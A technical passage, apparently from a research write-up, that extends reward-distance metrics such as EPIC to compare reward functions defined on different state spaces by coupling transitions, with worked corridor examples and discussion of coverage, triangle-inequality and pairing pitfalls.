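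Research on transfer between tasks has the same problem. Visús, García and Fernández (2021), in *A Taxonomy of Similarity Metrics for Markov Decision Processes*, note that tasks with different states or actions need mapping functions, and that building these requires knowing whether and how the tasks are related. Yet one reward-based distance in their survey averages the squared difference between two rewards at the same state and action, so it can't be used until such a map exists. Another survey, *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), presents EPIC, DARD and STARC as the distance metrics for rewards. There seems to be no published extension of these metrics to two state spaces, so the distance below is derived here from the published formulas.

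### The coupled distance

Let μ₁ and μ₂ be coverage distributions over the transitions of the two models, and let C₁ and C₂ be the canonical rewards, each computed inside its own model. Standardise each one by subtracting its mean m and dividing by its standard deviation σ:

Z₁(x) = (C₁(x) − m₁) / σ₁  and  Z₂(y) = (C₂(y) − m₂) / σ₂

Here x is a transition of the first model and y a transition of the second. Now take a coupling κ of μ₁ and μ₂ and draw pairs (x, y) from it. The correlation over those pairs is

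ρ_κ = E[Z₁(x) Z₂(y)]

and the coupled distance is the Pearson distance that results, D_κ = √((1 − ρ_κ)/2). Every coupling of μ₁ and μ₂ leaves the means and standard deviations as they were, so the choice of κ affects the distance only through this one average.

Expanding a square gives a second form. Since Z₁ and Z₂ both have variance 1,

E[(Z₁(x) − Z₂(y))²] = 1 − 2ρ_κ + 1 = 4D_κ²

so D_κ is half the root-mean-square gap between paired standardised rewards. Gleave and colleagues use this identity to prove that the Pearson distance is a pseudometric. It holds for any two random variables with a joint distribution, whatever sets they come from.

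EPIC is the special case where the two models are the same, both rewards use the same distributions, and κ pairs every transition with itself. Mémoli, Vose and Williamson (2024), in *Geometry and Stability of Supervised Learning Problems*, call this κ the diagonal coupling. The diagonal coupling gives DARD if C₁ and C₂ use DARD's formula, and a STARC metric if they use VAL and the coverage distribution includes every transition. Skalse and colleagues show that the Pearson distance between two canonical rewards with mean zero is half the weighted L2 distance between the normalised rewards, and that one can always subtract the mean first.

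They also show how to estimate the other norms by sampling, which helps when the lists of transitions differ in length. A sum over 32 transitions isn't comparable with a sum over 50, but if averages replace the sums in both the normalisation and the final distance, the factors that depend on the length of the list cancel. The L1 version of the coupled distance is then the average absolute difference between paired rewards, after each reward function is divided by its own average absolute value.

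### What the separate calculations still have to agree on

Canonicalising in separate spaces requires some care because we have to choose the distributions it uses. For example, we can compare a reward on the four-cell corridor with an exact copy of itself, pairing every possible transition with itself. The reward is 1 for the step from cell 3 to cell 4 and 0 for everything else. We apply EPIC's formula to one copy with states drawn uniformly, and to the other with cell 4 drawn with probability 0.7 and each other cell with probability 0.1. The canonical rewards, omitting a constant, are as follows.

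| Step | Uniform states | Cell 4 favoured |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 → 3 and 4 → 3 | 0.225 | 0.63 |
| 3 → 2 | −0.25 | −0.70 |
| 3 → 4 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| the other four steps | 0 | 0 |

The two columns have a correlation of 0.66, so the distance between the reward and its copy is 0.41. They differ only by potential shaping, which doesn't change which policies are optimal but does lower the correlation. On a single state space, EPIC avoids this by using the same distributions for both rewards. With two state spaces, the distributions have to correspond, and so do the reference policies for VAL. The problem doesn't arise for rewards that depend only on the arriving state, because canonicalisation just subtracts a constant from them.

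A coupling of transitions also does not specify how to carry a policy from one model to the other. The regret bounds for EPIC and STARC limit the loss, measured by one reward function, from following a policy chosen using the other. Such a policy has to be defined in both models, so the bounds do not extend to the coupled distance without a further assumption.

### The corridor under two pairings

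In the old corridor, the reward is 1 for arriving in cell 4 and 0 otherwise. The new corridor has five cells and three candidate rewards. Candidate A gives 1 for arriving at the right end (cell 5), B for arriving at the left end (cell 1), and C for arriving next to the right end (cell 4). Each arrival cell in a corridor has equal weight, which is equivalent to drawing uniformly from the possible transitions because exactly two transitions end in each cell.

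The old reward has mean 0.25 and standard deviation √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each candidate has mean 0.20 and standard deviation √(0.20 × 0.80) = 0.4. Let t be the probability that a pair drawn from the coupling has reward 1 on both sides. Then the covariance is t minus the product of the means, and

ρ = (t − 0.25 × 0.20) / (0.433 × 0.4) = (t − 0.05) / 0.1732

We can pair the cells in order by laying both corridors along a line of length 1. Each old cell covers 0.25 of the line and each new cell covers 0.20. The probability of a pair is the length over which its two cells overlap.

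| | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 2 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Old 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

The old reward is 1 only in the bottom row, so we can read t from that row: 0.20 for A, 0 for B and 0.05 for C. The three distances are

- A: ρ = 0.15 / 0.1732 = 0.866, and √(0.134 / 2) = 0.259
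- B: ρ = −0.05 / 0.1732 = −0.289, and √(1.289 / 2) = 0.803
- C: ρ = 0, and √(1 / 2) = 0.707

The mirrored pairing reverses the old corridor before placing it on the line. The row for old cell 4 is then 0.20, 0.05, 0, 0, 0, so t is 0 for A, 0.20 for B and 0 for C.

| Candidate | Order-preserving | Mirrored | Range over all couplings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, right end | 0.259 | 0.803 | 0.259 to 0.803 |
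| B, left end | 0.803 | 0.259 | 0.259 to 0.803 |
| C, next to right end | 0.707 | 0.803 | 0.259 to 0.803 |

A and B swap ranks when we change the pairing, though neither reward has changed. A isn't at 0 under the order-preserving pairing because its goal has 20% of the weight and the old goal has 25%.

The correlation doesn't take into account how close two goals are, so having its goal one step from the right end doesn't by itself bring C closer to the old reward. Inside the five-cell corridor, the EPIC distance between A and C is 0.79, the same as between A and B. C is slightly closer than B to the old reward only because new cell 4 overlaps a little with old cell 4.

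The last column follows from the two-by-two table of arrivals at the right end, which allowed any t from 0 to 0.20. The same limits apply to every candidate because each rewards one cell in five. A mixture of two couplings is also a coupling, and ρ changes linearly with the mixing weight, so someone free to choose the coupling can report any distance from 0.259 to 0.803 for any candidate.

With more cells, both ends of the range fall. For corridors of 100 and 101 cells, each with one goal cell, the range runs from 0.05 to 0.711. A pairing that never matches the goals then gives almost the same result as one that matches cells at random.

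### The extreme couplings

If we draw x and y independently, the average of the product is the product of the averages:

ρ = E[Z₁(x)] × E[Z₂(y)] = 0 × 0 = 0

When the pairing is uninformative, the distance is √(1/2) ≈ 0.707 for any two rewards, even between a reward and itself. A coupled distance near 0.707 can therefore mean that the rewards are unrelated, that the pairing is uninformative, or both.

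At the other extreme, we can choose the coupling that gives the smallest distance. By the second form above, this coupling minimises the average of (Z₁(x) − Z₂(y))². The smallest coupled distance is exactly half the 2-Wasserstein distance between the two distributions of standardised reward values. The 2-Wasserstein distance is the smallest root-mean-square distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other.

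This holds because any coupling of transitions also pairs reward values, so it can't give a smaller gap than the best pairing of values, and any pairing of values comes from some coupling of transitions. To construct that coupling, we draw a pair of values, then draw x at random from the old transitions with the first value and y from the new transitions with the second. Each side keeps its coverage distribution, and the gap between the values is unchanged.

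The best pairing of two lists of numbers sorts both and matches them in order. The standardised old reward is −0.577 with probability 0.75 and 1.732 with probability 0.25. Each candidate's standardised reward is −0.5 with probability 0.80 and 2 with probability 0.20. Sorting and matching these values gives three groups.

| Probability | Old value | New value | Squared gap | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
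| 0.75 | −0.577 | −0.5 | 0.006 | 0.0045 |
| 0.05 | 1.732 | −0.5 | 4.982 | 0.2491 |
| 0.20 | 1.732 | 2 | 0.072 | 0.0144 |

The contributions add up to 0.268. The square root is 0.518, and half of that is 0.259, as in the corridor table.

This calculation doesn't use the cells, so A, B and C get the same result because each has one high value in five. In the old corridor, the reward for the right end and the reward for the left end have identical lists of values, so the most favourable coupling puts them at distance 0. Yet their EPIC distance is 0.82, and an agent that follows one does as badly as possible on the other. A method that searches for a coupling therefore needs information besides the agreement between reward values.

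Negating a reward changes the sign of ρ, so D_κ(R₁, R₂)² + D_κ(R₁, −R₂)² = 1 under any fixed coupling κ. The coupling that maximises the distance between R₁ and R₂ is therefore the one that minimises the distance between R₁ and −R₂. The distance reaches 1 only if the values of R₁ and −R₂ have the same standardised distribution. This can't happen when both rewards are mostly zero with a few high values, which is why the corridor's maximum is 0.803.

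### When the triangle inequality holds

A pseudometric must obey the triangle inequality. With three models, this depends on how the three couplings fit together. Suppose κ₁₂ pairs the first model with the second, and κ₂₃ pairs the second with the third. The gluing lemma, which Mémoli and colleagues state, guarantees a joint distribution over triples (x, y, w) that agrees with both. One way to build it is to draw y first and then draw x and w independently from y's partners on each side. The resulting coupling of the first and third models is

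κ₁₃(x, w) = Σ_y κ₁₂(x, y) κ₂₃(y, w) / μ₂(y)

Any coupling κ₁₃ that comes from such a joint distribution satisfies the triangle inequality. All three standardised rewards are now random variables on the same triples, and

Z₁ − Z₃ = (Z₁ − Z₂) + (Z₂ − Z₃)

The root-mean-square size of a sum is at most the sum of the root-mean-square sizes. Halving both sides gives D₁₃ ≤ D₁₂ + D₂₃.

*A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes* (Tao, Xu and You, 2025) is a published precedent for this kind of argument. It measures how far a state of one process is from a state of another. For each action, it adds the difference between the rewards to γ times the Wasserstein distance between the next-state distributions, then takes the largest of these sums. The paper proves a triangle inequality across three processes with different state spaces by gluing the optimal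 transport plans. However, the measure uses raw rewards, so rescaling a reward changes it, and it assumes that all the processes have the same actions.

The triangle inequality can fail if we choose the third coupling separately. Suppose we have two copies of the old four-cell corridor, with the same reward, and the new five-cell corridor with candidate A. If we pair each copy with the new corridor in order, both distances are 0.259, so the copies should be at most 0.518 apart. But if we use the mirrored pairing between the copies, their goals never match, ρ is −1/3, and the distance is 0.816.

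Composing the couplings by the formula above gives a distance within the limit. The probability that both copies are at their right ends is (0.05² + 0.20²) / 0.20 = 0.2125. The correlation is (0.2125 − 0.0625) / 0.1875 = 0.8, and the distance is √0.1 = 0.316. Another valid gluing places all three corridors on the same line of length 1, which pairs each old cell with itself and gives a distance of 0. So the two original couplings don't determine the third.

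This affects the use of a proxy for the true reward. If the proxy is defined in another model, the triangle inequality gives a bound only for a coupling that passes through the proxy's model. The bound does not apply to a learned reward compared with the true one under an unrelated pairing. Taking the minimum over all couplings restores the inequality for every triple, because the 2-Wasserstein distance is a metric, but that minimum has the defect described above.

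### Blurred pairings put a floor under the distance

Composing the couplings gives a distance of 0.316 between the two copies of the old corridor, even though their rewards are identical. This happens because composing through the five-cell corridor pairs each old cell with several cells in the other copy, and those cells don't all have the same reward. Any many-to-many pairing can have this effect.

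The size of the effect depends on one number. For each new transition y, let Z̄₁(y) be the average of Z₁ over the old transitions that κ pairs with y. Then

ρ_κ = E[Z̄₁(y) Z₂(y)] ≤ b

where b is the standard deviation of Z̄₁. The inequality is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, together with the fact that Z₂ has standard deviation 1. So every reward on the new model, whatever it is, satisfies

D_κ ≥ √((1 − b)/2)

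If, for each new transition, the old reward is the same for all its partners, b is 1 and the floor is 0. If the pairing is independent, b is 0 and the floor is 0.707.

Under the order-preserving pairing of the corridors, averaging the old reward over each new cell's partners gives 0, 0, 0, 0.25 and 1. These averages have a variance of 0.15, compared with 0.1875 for the old reward, so b = √(0.15/0.1875) = 0.894 and the floor is 0.230. A reward of 0.25 for arriving in new cell 4 and 1 for arriving in new cell 5 reaches this floor. A designer is unlikely to choose that reward for this task, but it ranks ahead of A under this pairing.

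The same argument works in the other direction. Averaging A over the partners of each old cell gives 0, 0, 0 and 0.8, which is a multiple of the old reward. Under this pairing, no reward on the old corridor can be closer to A than 0.259, which is exactly the distance between A and the old reward. The 0.259 is therefore not evidence that the two rewards disagree.

Even a little random pairing can put a reward at a noticeable distance from itself. Suppose a coupling of one model with itself pairs each transition with itself, except that a fraction ε of the time it draws the partner independently. Then ρ between a reward and itself is 1 − ε, and the distance is √(ε/2), which is 0.10 when ε is 2% and 0.22 when ε is 10%. When Gleave and colleagues sampled maze transitions from a policy that acts at random, the two learned rewards that trained good policies were only 0.04 and 0.07 from the true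 reward. A coupling with 2% random partners would hide differences that small.

Some standard algorithms deliberately spread each item's probability over several partners. In *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026) describe one such method, entropic regularisation, which makes couplings faster to compute by penalising departures from the independent coupling. They point out that the regularised transport cost from a distribution to itself is generally not zero. A common correction, called the Sinkhorn divergence, subtracts half of each distribution's cost to itself. The coupled distance has no such correction, and a strong enough penalty brings it close to 0.707 for any pair of rewards. Reporting the floor next to the distance would at least show how much of the distance comes from this spreading.

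### Free couplings and couplings that come from a correspondence

The range from 0.259 to 0.803 covers every coupling of transitions, including many that don't reflect any sensible way to relate the two corridors. A free coupling of the eight possible transitions in one corridor with the ten in the other has 7 × 9 = 63 adjustable numbers, while a coupling of the cells has only 3 × 4 = 12.

The difference matters because transitions share states. The transitions from cell 2 to cell 3 and from cell 3 to cell 4 both involve cell 3, and a correspondence between states, unlike a free coupling, has to treat cell 3 the same way in both.

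To bring candidate C down to 0.259, a free coupling must sometimes match old cell 4 with one new cell at the start of a step and a different one at the end. It has to pair every arrival in new cell 4 with an arrival in old cell 4, the right end of the old corridor. The agent can't stay still in new cell 4, so all of C's arrivals there are moves from a neighbouring cell, with a total probability of 0.20. Half of the arrivals in old cell 4 come from an agent that is already there and walks into the wall. The other half are moves, with a total probability of only 0.125. The coupling must therefore pair moves into new cell 4, with a total probability of at least 0.075, with standing still in old cell 4.

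No map from new cells to old cells can reproduce this match, even if we relabel the actions in each cell. The map would have to send new cell 4, and no other cell, to old cell 4. An agent can stay still in new cell 5, so that cell must map to an old cell where staying still is possible. Only old cells 1 and 4 allow this, and only new cell 4 can map to old cell 4, so new cell 5 must map to old cell 1. The step from new cell 4 to new cell 5 would then become a step from old cell 4 to old cell 1, which is impossible.

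For A, the map that sends new cells 1 to 5 to old cells 1, 1, 2, 3 and 4 turns every possible step between new cells into a possible step between old cells. Its mirror image does the same for B. Requiring a map of this kind rules out the perfect match for C, but still gives no way to choose between A and B.

Since a map that carries μ₁ to μ₂ is one kind of coupling, minimising over all couplings cannot give a larger distance than minimising over such maps. *TERRA* (2026), which concerns transfer between task domains, applies the same reasoning to a different discrepancy, where pairing each state and action with its image under a map is an admissible coupling. Under certain conditions, the smallest discrepancy over all couplings is therefore at most twice the error of the best map. A low minimum over all couplings is weaker evidence that two rewards agree than a low minimum over maps, because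 there may be no map that achieves it.

A coupling of transitions needs more than a correspondence between states. Suppose we take an old transition (s, a, s') and translate s and s' separately, using the probabilities in the order-preserving table. Old cell 1 becomes new cell 1 with probability 0.8 and new cell 2 with probability 0.2. Old cell 2 becomes new cell 2 with probability 0.6 and new cell 3 with probability 0.4. A step from old cell 1 to old cell 2 therefore becomes a jump from new cell 1 to new cell 3 with probability 0.32, and a step from new cell 2 to itself with probability 0.12. Neither is possible in the new corridor, so 44% of the translations of this step are invalid, and the translated transitions don't follow the coverage distribution we chose for the new model. We then have to either translate s and s' jointly or accept a different coverage distribution.

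## Choosing the transitions, and pairing them through shared observations

The coupled distance takes the two coverage distributions as given, so we have to choose them before we can choose a coupling. Even on a single state space, the choice of coverage can determine whether a bad reward looks good.

### Coverage on one state space

Gleave and colleagues tested this on the four learned rewards from PointMaze, their simulated maze in which a wall stands between the agent and the goal. They sampled transitions from a random policy, an expert policy, and a mixture that has a 5% chance of switching between the two at each step. The table gives each reward's EPIC distance from the true reward, multiplied by 1,000, and the return of policies trained on it (−5.19 for the true reward).

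| Reward | Random policy | Expert policy | Mixture | Return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learned by regression | 35.8 | 33.7 | 26.1 | −5.47 |
| Learned from preferences | 68.7 | 100 | 56.8 | −5.57 |
| Learned from demonstrations, states only | 572 | 520 | 404 | −27.3 |
| Learned from demonstrations, states and actions | 776 | 930 | 894 | −30.7 |
| Mirage | 17.0 | 0.05 | 397 | −30.4 |

The choice hardly matters for the four learned rewards. Their order is the same in all three columns, and each distance changes by less than a factor of two.

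Gleave and colleagues designed the fifth reward, Mirage, to make the method fail. It equals the true reward everywhere except near one state on the far side of the wall, where it gives a higher reward than at the real goal. The random policy rarely gets that far, and going there would not raise the expert's return. When either policy supplies the transitions, Mirage appears closer to the true reward than any of the learned rewards, yet a policy trained on it does about as badly as one trained on the worst of them. Only the mixture visits the false goal often enough for the method to detect the difference.

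The uncertainty of the estimate gives a partial warning. Under the random policy, the 95% interval for Mirage runs from 3.49 to 35.2, because the result depends on whether a sample includes a few visits to the false goal. The interval for the regression reward is much narrower, from 35.5 to 36.1. But under the expert policy, the upper limit for Mirage is only 0.09, so the interval gives no sign of a problem.

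We can reproduce the effect in the four-cell corridor. The first reward gives 1 for arriving in cell 4, and the second adds 2 for arriving in cell 1. An agent that starts in cell 1 does best under the second reward by walking into the left wall forever, which earns none of the 8.1 available under the first. If half of the sampled transitions end in cell 4 and 0.1% end in cell 1, the correlation between the two rewards is 0.992 and the EPIC distance is 0.06. If 10% end in cell 1 instead, the distance is 0.52.

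EPIC's regret bound still holds in the first case, because its constant K becomes very large. The policy that walks into the left wall makes the same transition at every step, and the coverage distribution gives that transition a probability of at most 0.001, so K is at least 1,000. Sampling from the best policies for both rewards would keep K small, but Gleave and colleagues note that finding those policies is often impractical, and they recommend broad coverage of plausible transitions instead. Where training is practical, one can add episodes from policies trained on each reward, since a policy trained on Mirage tends to go to the false goal.

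Coverage can also be too narrow or too broad for the learned rewards. In one test, Gleave and colleagues confined the random policy to a small square that excluded the goal. The regression reward, which trains a good policy, was then farther from the true reward (0.71) than one of the rewards that train a bad policy (0.56). In another test, they drew states and next states independently, so most transitions were impossible jumps. The ranking stayed the same, but the four distances were closer together, between 0.40 and 0.63. They report that EPIC's ranking changed under only one of four such distributions, but their table also shows the two worst rewards swapping places under a policy that walks to the corner opposite the goal.

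### Small average error and large regret

A learned reward can contain false goals that nobody designed. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) learned rewards from preferences between pairs of trajectories, then froze each reward and trained a new agent on it from scratch. In a simulated running task, they varied how long the original agent trained between rounds of data collection. Longer training raised the original agent's returns but lowered those of the new agents, probably because a well-trained agent supplies mostly high-reward trajectories, so the reward model learns little about the poor states in which a new agent begins.

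In a smaller experiment, those states are in the outer of two rooms. The agent should stay in the inner room, and the original agent usually does, so the data contain little about the outer one. Some reward networks gave states in the outer room a higher reward than any state in the inner room, and agents trained on those networks could end up with a return near zero. Averaging five networks lowered these falsely high rewards enough to prevent the failure. An EPIC distance computed only on the original agent's transitions would have missed them, as it missed Mirage.

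*Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) proves a limit of this kind for reward learning in general. Let ε be the approximation error of the reward models available to the learner, and let C be a coverage coefficient, which grows as the data become less representative of what a good policy does. For every learning method, some true reward makes the expected regret at least √(Cε)/48. More data doesn't reduce this bound, which can be large even when ε is small. The result holds even if the learner knows everything about the problem except the true reward.

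### When most transitions are missing

Narrow samples cause another problem for EPIC, before it computes the correlation. Its canonical formula averages the reward over jumps between all pairs of states, but a log of past behaviour contains rewards only for the recorded steps. A 10 by 10 grid has 10,000 pairs of cells, but an agent that moves one cell at a time can make fewer than 400 different transitions.

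*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* shows how missing transitions distort the result. The usual estimate adds up the recorded rewards and divides by the number of transitions the formula requires, so every missing transition counts as a reward of 0. In a test with eight states, every reward was 1 plus random potential shaping, which canonicalisation should remove. With all transitions present, the canonical reward of a given transition was the same in each of 1,000 simulations. With a third of them missing, its standard deviation was 2.84, and with 77% missing it was 7.36, so the leftover shaping was several times larger than the reward itself.

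The paper's remedy is the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance, or SRRD. It averages over the successors that actually occur in the sample and adds four terms:

C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', B, S₁) − R(s, B, S₂) − γR(S₃, B, S₄) + γ²R(S₁, B, S₅) − γR(S₂, B, S₆) + γR(S₃, B, S₆) − γ²R(S₄, B, S₅)]

B is again a random action. S₁ stands for the states that follow s', and S₂ for those that follow s. S₃ stands for all the states where sampled transitions begin, and S₄ for their successors. S₅ stands for the states that follow those in S₁, and S₆ for the states that follow those in S₂.

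The first three terms inside the brackets have the same form as EPIC's. Because they now average over different sets of states, they leave some shaping behind, and the four new terms cancel it. For example, γR(s', B, S₁) leaves γ²Φ(S₁). The term γ²R(S₁, B, S₅) cancels that but introduces γ³Φ(S₅), which the last term cancels. Only the last two terms use steps that may never occur, from S₃ to S₆ and from S₄ to S₅. Some of these steps are still recorded ones, because S₃ includes S₂ and S₄ includes S₁.

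The paper also derives upper bounds on the leftover shaping. Relative to the size of the rewards, SRRD's bound is a third of EPIC's and half of DARD's, provided that few ordinary forward steps are missing. Part of this advantage may arise because the paper divides the error by the number of terms in each formula, and SRRD's formula has twice as many terms as the other two.

The experiments give more direct support. On a grid of 20 by 20 cells, the researchers sampled a reward and a shaped copy of it separately, so the correct distance was 0. SRRD approached 0 with fewer transitions than EPIC or DARD. When the agent could move only to neighbouring cells, EPIC was hardly better than a plain correlation without canonicalisation. In a further test, the researchers used each distance to identify which agent a reward came from by finding the most similar labelled rewards. Across 28 combinations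 of domain and reward type, SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 and than DARD in 24. Its largest lead over EPIC was 78.3% to 63.7%, in a simulated drone battle, but many gaps were only one to three percentage points.

SRRD makes better use of the recorded transitions, but it can't detect a false goal that none of them reaches. It also compares rewards only on the transitions that both samples contain. Two models with different state spaces have no such transitions. SRRD can still canonicalise each model's reward, but another method has to pair the transitions.

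### Two models, two sets of weights

With two models, we choose a coverage distribution for each, and the same situation can be more common under one than under the other. In the corridor, the rewarded cell has probability 1/4 under one distribution and 1/5 under the other. This mismatch is the only reason candidate A was at distance 0.259 from the old reward under the order-preserving pairing.

We can quantify this effect for any two rewards that are 1 at a goal and 0 elsewhere. Let the goals have weights p and q, with p the larger, and suppose that every transition that reaches the goal with weight q has a partner that reaches the other goal. Both rewards are then 1 with probability q, and the correlation simplifies to

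ρ = √( q(1 − p) / (p(1 − q)) )

With p = 1/4 and q = 1/5, this is √0.75 = 0.866, as before. Suppose instead that one model's coverage comes from a skilled policy that spends 20% of its time at the goal, and the other's from a clumsy policy that spends 2% there. Then ρ is 0.29 and the distance is 0.60. A user could easily take that for a serious disagreement, although the two rewards have the same goal and the difference comes from the mismatch in coverage. Mirage showed the opposite error, in which poor coverage can hide a difference between rewards.

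If we trust a map between the models, we can use it to make the weights agree. One map from the previous section sends new cells 1 to 5 to old cells 1, 1, 2, 3 and 4. We give each old cell the total weight of the new cells mapped to it, so old cell 1 gets 0.4, because two new cells map to it, and the other old cells get 0.2 each. The old reward now has mean 0.2, like the candidates, and each new cell is paired with exactly one old cell.

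- A is 1 exactly when the old reward is 1, so ρ = 1 and the distance is 0.
- B and C are never 1 together with the old reward. For both, ρ = (0 − 0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.8) = −0.25, and the distance is √(1.25/2) = 0.791.

We could also carry the old weights forward. New cells 3, 4 and 5 then get 0.25 each, but the map doesn't determine how to divide old cell 1's weight of 0.25 between new cells 1 and 2. We split it evenly in the last column of the table.

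| Candidate | Equal weights in each model | New weights carried back | Old weights carried forward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, right end | 0.259 | 0 | 0 |
| B, left end | 0.803 | 0.791 | 0.780 |
| C, next to right end | 0.707 | 0.791 | 0.816 |

A ranks first in every column, but the order of B and C changes, and B's value in the last column depends on how the 0.25 is split. B rises to 0.816 if new cell 1 gets all of it and falls to about 0.707 if that cell gets almost none. Differences of this size between B and C therefore reflect the weights more than the goals. Carrying weights back from the new model avoids the arbitrary split and makes sense when the new model describes the environment where the agent will act.

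### States with no counterpart

A coupling must match all the probability in each model with probability in the other, including the probability on states that the other model doesn't contain. Consider the two robots whose maps cover rooms 1 to 4 and rooms 3 to 6. Suppose that both rewards give 1 for arriving in room 4, the second also gives 5 for room 6, and every room on a robot's map has equal weight. Rooms 3 and 4 can each be paired with themselves, but rooms 1 and 2 then have to be paired with rooms 5 and 6, although they are different places. However we pair them, the distance is 0.75, because the first reward is 0 in both room 1 and room 2.

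A partial coupling leaves some probability unmatched. If we pair only rooms 3 and 4 and compute the correlation over them, the distance is 0, but this leaves out room 6, just as subtracting the rewards on the shared rooms would. We can detect this problem by computing how much of each reward's variance lies on the unmatched states. For the second robot, rooms 5 and 6 account for 85% of the variance, so we learn little about its behaviour from a distance based on the other 15%.

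It also matters how the unmatched transitions are chosen, because a search that is free to choose them will discard those where the rewards disagree. Under the order-preserving pairing of the corridors, discarding the 5% of probability where A and the old reward disagree reduces A's distance from the old reward to 0. Discarding 35% does the same for C, although C rewards the wrong cell.

An unbalanced coupling is a softer version of the same idea. It pairs everything it can, but allows the total weights on each side to differ from the coverage distributions, subject to a penalty that the user sets. This could repair the corridor's mismatch automatically by cutting the weight of old cell 4 from 0.25 to 0.20. But if the matching criterion depends on the rewards and the penalty is low, it can also reduce the weight of any transition where the rewards conflict. Both methods are safer when something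 other than the rewards, such as sensor readings or the robots' floor plans, determines which states lack a partner. The unmatched weight should then be reported with the distance.

### Feeding the same episodes to both models

Recorded episodes can determine both the weights and the pairing. Suppose a log contains raw sensor readings and actions, and each model has an encoder that converts a reading into one of its own states. The encoders turn each recorded step into a transition x of one model and a transition y of the other. The list of pairs (x, y) is a coupling, and the frequencies of x and y in the list are the two coverage distributions. To find the distance, we canonicalise each reward within its own model, then compute the correlation between the two canonicalised rewards over the list of pairs.

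In the corridor, such a log can show whether candidate A's distance of 0.259 reflects a real disagreement. Suppose the physical corridor is 10 metres long and the logged positions are spread evenly along it. The old model divides the corridor into four cells of 2.5 metres and the new one into five cells of 2 metres. Encoding the log both ways then gives exactly the order-preserving pairing. The two rewards disagree when the agent is between 7.5 and 8 metres from the left end, which is 5% of the time, and the distance of 0.259 measures that disagreement. If instead the final cell of each model covers the same stretch of floor, the log contains no disagreements and the distance is 0. The two reward tables are the same in both situations, so the log is needed to distinguish them.

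A shared log also removes two difficulties from the previous section. The state distributions used for canonicalisation correspond, because both come from the same recorded moments. The triangle inequality holds for any number of models that encode the same log, because their canonical rewards are all lists of numbers over the same recorded steps.

If the log already contains the true rewards, we can use those values without having the first model. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends distance metrics for offline evaluation in this case because they don't require training a policy.

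### Rewards on images against rewards on simulator states

Researchers already make this kind of comparison, usually without describing it as a comparison between two state spaces. When Rocamonde and colleagues used CLIP to reward simulated agents in 2023, CLIP computed rewards from images, while the reference rewards in two simple control tasks used the simulator's state. The renderer turns each state into one image, so each state is paired with its own image.

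They showed that when the reference reward is 1 in goal states and 0 elsewhere, the correlation equals the amount by which the average CLIP score is higher in goal states than in other states, multiplied by the standard deviation of the reference reward and divided by that of the CLIP score. The distance therefore measures how well CLIP separates goal states from the rest, but it also depends on what fraction of the recorded states are goal states. Suppose CLIP's average scores for the two groups differ by twice the standard deviation within each group. If half of the recorded states are goal states, the correlation is 0.71 and the distance is 0.38. If 2% are, the correlation is 0.27 and the distance is 0.60, although CLIP has not changed.

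How the images are rendered also affects the result. In the kneeling task, the humanoid succeeded 36% of the time with the simulator's original colours and camera. More realistic textures raised this to 91%, and moving the camera as well raised it to 100%. The task and the humanoid's possible poses stayed the same, so the distance between an image reward and a state reward can change with the renderer alone.

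For the humanoid, human labels were used in place of a reference reward, and the labelled images came from policies trained with the largest CLIP model. The smaller CLIP models were therefore scored on states visited by those policies. If a smaller model gave high reward to the wrong states, those states might not appear in the labelled images.

*Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations* (Kim, Heo and colleagues, 2025) reports numerical distances between learned rewards and hand-written ones. Its method, REDS, learns a reward from videos in which each moment is labelled with the current subtask, such as reaching for a door handle or pulling the door. The paper compares REDS and three other video-based rewards with the hand-written reward for each task in Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. The hand-written rewards use information from the simulator, such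 as object positions. All the rewards were computed on the same episodes, none of which were used to train REDS.

| Task | REDS | VIPER | Rank2Reward | ORIL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Door Open | 0.491 | 0.593 | 0.565 | 0.707 |
| Push | 0.538 | 0.614 | 0.684 | 0.707 |
| Peg Insert Side | 0.467 | 0.597 | 0.581 | 0.699 |
| Sweep Into | 0.467 | 0.625 | 0.641 | 0.700 |

ORIL's distances are close to 0.707, which could be due to either its reward or the pairing. The other three methods have lower distances on the same episodes with the same pairing, so the cause here must be ORIL's reward. Scoring several rewards on one record has the practical advantage of allowing this comparison.

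REDS is closest to the reference in every task, though its distances correspond to correlations of only 0.42 to 0.56. It may still be a good reward. In Push, where its distance is largest, agents trained on REDS outperformed agents trained on the hand-written reward. Engineers designed the hand-written rewards to make learning easier, so a reward's distance from them can differ from its distance from the intended goal.

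Kim and colleagues also report a distance of 0.071 for REDS on a real furniture-assembly task, where the other three methods scored between 0.60 and 0.70. This distance isn't comparable with the Meta-World ones because it is measured against subtask labels that people gave to the videos, not against an independent reward on physical states. REDS trains by minimising the EPIC distance to labels of this kind, so the low value shows that it learned to predict them in new videos.

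### Outside the record

A shared record gives no information about situations it doesn't contain. Kim and colleagues measured their distances on episodes from a policy trained on expert demonstrations, the kind of coverage that put Mirage 0.00005 from the truth. A new agent starts out clumsy and visits very different states. Kim and colleagues saw this problem in training, where adding episodes of poor performance to the expert videos improved the agents that learned from the reward.

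*Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) studies which recorded transitions to label with rewards when labels are expensive. If the optimal policy depends on a feature that never varies in the recorded data, no way of choosing transitions to label can recover that feature's effect on the reward. A distance between rewards computed from recorded data has the same limitation. If the lamp in the corridor was on throughout the log, a reward that requires the lamp to be on and a reward that ignores it will be at distance 0.

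### Whether both encodings describe the same event

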